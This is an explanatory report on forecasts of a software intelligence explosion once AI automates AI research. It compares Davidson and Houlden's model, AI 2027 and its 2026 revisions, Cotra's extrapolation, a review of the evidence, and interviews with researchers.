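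The formula assumes that labour can replace experiment compute fairly well, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the elasticity is 0.7, as in American manufacturing, even unlimited labour would make progress at most about five times as fast, and the median input is impossible.

They started from an estimate of *r* for computer vision, 1.4, and made five adjustments, two upwards and three downwards. The estimate rose as high as 4 and then fell to 1.2.

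The least certain input is how much training efficiency can improve before it reaches its limits. The estimate ranges from a factor of a million (10^6) to a factor of 10^16. One of its two parts is the gap between AI and human learning efficiency. A person's brain performs perhaps 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning, and Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI able to automate research will need 10^28 to train. That is a gap of four orders of magnitude, which they widen to a range of two to six.

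The second part is how far human learning falls short of what is possible. The brain has about 10^14 connections but receives only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one a second. Language models learn most efficiently from about 20 pieces of text per parameter. If that rule applied to brains, the brain would get far too little data for its size, and the same ability might need 10,000 to 100,000 times less computing. Better teaching material might cut this by another factor of 3 to 300, and learning methods that biology rules out by another 3 to 100. Together with a few smaller items, these guesses came to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper figure to 10 in case they had counted some gains twice.

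Nobody has observed an efficiency gain on this scale. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold in seven years, which is less than three orders of magnitude. The comparison with the brain makes further large gains plausible, but it is not evidence that researchers could find them quickly or without bigger experiments.

### One path by hand

With every input at its median, the first doubling takes three months divided by eight, or about 11.4 days. The exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05, so the second doubling takes 2^−0.05 ≈ 0.97 times as long, or about 11 days. Eleven orders of magnitude correspond to 11 years of AI progress at the old pace, or 88 doublings, so *r* falls by 1.2/88 with each doubling. Repeating these steps gives the rest of the path.

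| Doublings completed | *r* | Length of the next doubling | Time since the start | AI progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 9 days | 3.3 months | 1.3 years |
| 15 | 0.99 | 8.6 days | 4.7 months | 1.9 years |
| 20 | 0.93 | 9 days | 6.1 months | 2.5 years |
| 30 | 0.79 | 12 days | 9.4 months | 3.8 years |
| 40 | 0.65 | 27 days | 15 months | 5.0 years |

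On this path, the first year brings about 4.4 years of progress. The acceleration ends after less than five months, when *r* falls below 1. By then, software is improving only about a third faster than on the first day, so most of the speed comes from the initial jump rather than the feedback loop.

### The results and what drives them

The full simulation repeatedly draws each input at random from its range, independently of the others. It draws the distance to the limits uniformly and the other inputs log-uniformly, so an initial speed-up between 2x and 4x is as likely as one between 16x and 32x.

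| AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year figures to 60% and 20%. They conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before and might be more than ten times as fast. They don't expect it to be 30 times as fast unless AI finds a fundamentally different way to make progress.

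We can check how much the feedback loop contributes by leaving it out. If software progress stayed at its initial speed for a year, making three years of AI progress in that year would require an initial speed-up of at least 6 times, since software supplied half of past progress. About 60% of the draws are that high. Ten years of progress would require a speed-up of at least 20 times, and 17% of draws reach that. These shares are almost the same as the simulation's results, because runs that slow down or come near the ceiling roughly offset runs that accelerate. The one-year figures therefore mostly reflect the guess about the initial speed-up.

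The feedback loop matters more for the four-month figures. Without it, only 21% of draws would fit three years of progress into four months, and none would fit ten years.

Davidson and Houlden largely agree with critics who say that percentages like these lend false precision to guesswork. They write that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted" and that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. But their main conclusion doesn't need much precision. Anyone who expects full automation to make software progress at least six times as fast for a whole year should expect three years of progress in that year.

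They also tested two changes to the model. Allowing for the need to retrain each new AI hardly affected the one-year results. In the other version, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before it takes over the research completely, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%. Because that version begins when software is less advanced, it uses a higher *r* and a more distant ceiling. The increase therefore doesn't show that gradual automation itself makes progress faster. The gradual version resembles events since 2025 more closely than a sudden start does.

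### What a millionfold gain would mean

Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so six years of progress would be a millionfold increase. Ryan Greenblatt estimated that this might mean 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Davidson and Houlden apply his estimate to a company that starts with 30,000 AI researchers.

| | Before | After |
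|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 30,000 | 30 million |
| Thinking speed compared with a human | 30 times | 120 times |
| Ability | Equal to a top human expert | Above a top expert by about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one |

The total amount of thinking rises 4,000-fold, and the rest of the millionfold gain goes into ability. On this estimate, even after six years of progress, the AI would be only three times as far above a top expert as the top expert is above a median one. The AI workforce would have a far larger advantage in numbers and speed, doing as much thinking in a day as 3.6 billion people.

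This is one forecaster's conversion between things that have no common unit. A developer could also use the same gain to run fewer copies of a more capable model.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a team led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a faster takeoff. In it, AI systems become better than the best human programmers early in 2027, and superintelligence follows within about a year. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculate that their model gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the scenario's median.

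Kokotajlo's team estimated how long human researchers would take to get from one milestone to the next without AI, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work. For example, if people needed ten years and AI made progress 25 times as fast, the step would take about five months. This method depends less on *r* than the other forecast's does, and more on guesses about how long people would take to build something nobody has built.

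The forecasts also differ in how capable their AI researchers are. Davidson and Houlden assume AI researchers only as capable as the people they replace, while a "superhuman AI researcher" in *AI 2027* matches the best human researcher, including in judgement about which experiments to run. The *AI 2027* team's analysis gave a speed-up of 5-fold from superhuman programmers and 417-fold from superhuman researchers, whereas the highest value in Davidson and Houlden's range is 32. The faster forecast is therefore more plausible if excellent judgement can replace most experiments.

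By August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the team's views sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and calculated that this was five months ahead of the original scenario. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

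Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman researcher.

| What the method assumes | Date |
|---|---|
| AI's research judgement keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research work that AI does keeps rising on trend | Late 2027 |
| The gain in uplift from each ECI point keeps growing on trend | July or December 2027 |
| The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
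| The team's own model is right, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first method depends on extending a short recent trend in a quality that is hard to measure. It gives a date in 2027 without any further acceleration, so the forecast doesn't require an intelligence explosion beforehand.

The February date deserves the least weight. Even in the most aggressive version of the team's model, a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. Keeping only the runs that match that speed-up means relying on the extreme tail of a model that has just failed, for reasons the team could not work out. When the team also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted dates became later.

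The methods also don't provide independent confirmation, since most use data from one company and METR's report influenced the team more than anything else did. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that smaller increase, it would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.24, close to what forecasters had expected.

### Cotra's extrapolation

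Cotra offers a shorter argument for a similar date. About a year's worth of AI progress took AI from speeding up research modestly to doubling its pace. At the doubled pace, another year's worth takes six months, and she supposes that it would double the pace again. The next doubling would take three months and the one after that six weeks:

6 + 3 + 1½ + ¾ + … = 12 months

She calls this a naive extrapolation and expects software to reach its limits before progress becomes infinite, though she thinks those limits are very far away.

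This is Solomonoff's series again, with the pace of research in place of the speed of thought. It depends on every doubling of the pace requiring the same amount of progress. The table shows what happens if each doubling requires more progress than the last.

| Progress needed for each doubling of the pace, compared with the last | Next three doublings of the pace | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| The same (Cotra) | 6, 3 and 1.5 months | 1 year |
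| 1.5 times | 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months | 3 years |
| 2 times | 12, 12 and 12 months | No limit |

If METR is right, the pace has doubled only once so far, so we can't tell from the data which row is correct. Progress is very fast in all three. Even in the last row, research after three years is eight times as fast as it is now.

Cotra's assumption also implies strong returns to research. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the pace doubles after each year's worth of progress only if *r* stays at about 1.7 (with *p* at its median of 0.3). Their median estimate of *r* is 1.2, and they expect it to fall as software improves. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cotra, because Davidson and Houlden model the period after full automation. Before then, AI can also speed up research by learning to do tasks that people had to do.

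Design time is another obstacle, because the third doubling in Cotra's series takes six weeks and training a leading model takes about twice that long.

### A review of the evidence

In a September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues asked whether an intelligence explosion was possible at all. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic. Davidson and Eth also co-wrote it, so the review isn't an independent check on their earlier work.

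The review considers four sources of friction: diminishing returns, shortages of compute or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a fixed amount of time. The evidence suggests that diminishing returns wouldn't prevent an explosion, though the data are limited. The evidence on compute is mixed. Data could be a constraint in fields such as biology that rely on slow feedback from the real world. The reviewers found only indirect evidence, from economic models, on hard-to-automate tasks, and no direct evidence either way on fixed-time processes. They conclude that there is a "coherent pathway" to an explosion that fits the existing evidence.

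That is a fairly weak claim, and much of its support comes from estimates of *r*. The review gives an example using averages from three fields, in which λ is 1.40, β is 1.01 and *r* is therefore about 1.4. The first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, as it has recently, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

This result is sensitive to λ. A value above 1 is hard to believe, because it would mean that working in parallel makes researchers more productive. With the same *r* and a λ of 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about three years.

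The example also assumes that progress starts at its recent rate, even though AI has just taken over all the research. This makes the example too slow, because it leaves out the initial jump in speed that dominates Davidson and Houlden's simulation. If the jump made progress eight times as fast, every later doubling would take an eighth as long, and the 17 months would shrink to about two. The example also leaves out limits on compute and data. Its 17 months are therefore better read as an illustration of how *r* works than as a forecast.

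Chan and colleagues also extrapolate METR's time horizons and find that AI might complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. METR's November figures give a similar result. A time horizon of 27 hours at 50% reliability, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach about seven months of full-time work by then.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the reviewers, has given a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is only about automation, so someone could accept it and still expect *r* to be below 1, in which case progress would jump and then gradually slow down.

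### Forecasts after METR's report

Many people changed their forecasts in November 2026, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several of the changes. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) gives another estimate. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a podcast debate between Kokotajlo and the economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil.

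| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris | Superintelligence within a year | About one in three |
| Jurkovic | Superintelligence, with no deliberate slowdown | Median perhaps early 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | Explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
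| Erdil | The same | About 20% |

The forecasts are for different events, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. A superhuman AI researcher might need months or years to produce AI that surpasses experts in every field.

Patel made one of the largest changes to his forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. His new forecast depends on his analogy between AI research and mathematics, where persistence and combining known ideas achieve a great deal. If AI research depends more on judgement that nobody can quickly check, he changed his forecast too much.

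Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, well over a decade later than Kokotajlo's. In earlier work with Matthew Barnett, he doubted that a software intelligence explosion could improve algorithms more than about tenfold. In Davidson and Houlden's terms, that is one order of magnitude, or about one year's worth of progress, instead of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Erdil and Kokotajlo therefore disagree more about how soon a shortage of compute would stop the process than about whether AI can speed up research. Erdil's 20% chance before 2029 is still high for a sceptic, and Patel reports that the two men agreed the world needs a plan in either case.

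Mowshowitz accepts that superintelligence in 2027 is possible but worries that some people now treat it as the expected outcome. He points out that small differences in the rate of acceleration can shift the dates a lot. In the second row of the table for Cotra's series, for example, needing 1.5 times as much progress for each doubling turns one year into three.

### What researchers expected in 2025

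The November forecasts come mainly from people who follow the subject closely and often know one another. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 to get a wider range of opinion. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

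Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI gets very good at programming, then takes over parts of research under human direction, and eventually runs whole research projects. They disagreed about what would come next, with researchers at leading companies taking explosive growth more seriously than academics did.

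Company researchers may know more because they see unreleased models and internal results. They may also be biased, because they chose to work at companies trying to automate research and they gain financially if it succeeds. The interviews can't separate these explanations.

The sample also limits what we can infer about researchers in general. Field and colleagues looked for people who had published on self-improvement or attended workshops on related subjects, and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. Only 14% of the 182 people they invited took part, and those who dismiss the idea were probably less likely to spend an hour discussing it. The study is therefore better evidence about the reasons researchers give than about how many hold each view.

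Some of these expectations can already be checked. Four interviewees described a path from programming tasks of one or two hours to research projects of more than 40 hours. METR's latest time horizon of 27 hours is more than halfway to 40 hours, although its tasks are tidier than research projects. Seventeen interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI most useful for research to themselves. This is partly correct, since the leading companies have stronger models than they release. But they also still sell very capable ones, as other interviewees predicted, because they need the revenue.

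In a pilot study METR ran in 2025, experts gave a 20% chance that the pace of AI progress would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 8%. Just over a year later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which is more than 60% of the way to tripling on a logarithmic scale.

That makes both forecasts look low, especially the superforecasters', but it doesn't refute them, because the tripling has not happened and some movement towards it is compatible with an 8% chance. METR's estimate also covers only one company. With models from all developers included, it falls to 1.4 times, less than a third of the way to a tripling.

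People who expected fast progress may have underestimated it too. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Kokotajlo's model had given a chance of under 4% to what METR appears to have found. If METR's central estimate is right, the superforecasters, the experts and two of the best-known forecasters of rapid progress all guessed too low. If the true figure is nearer 1.3, Greenblatt was about right and the November revisions went too far.
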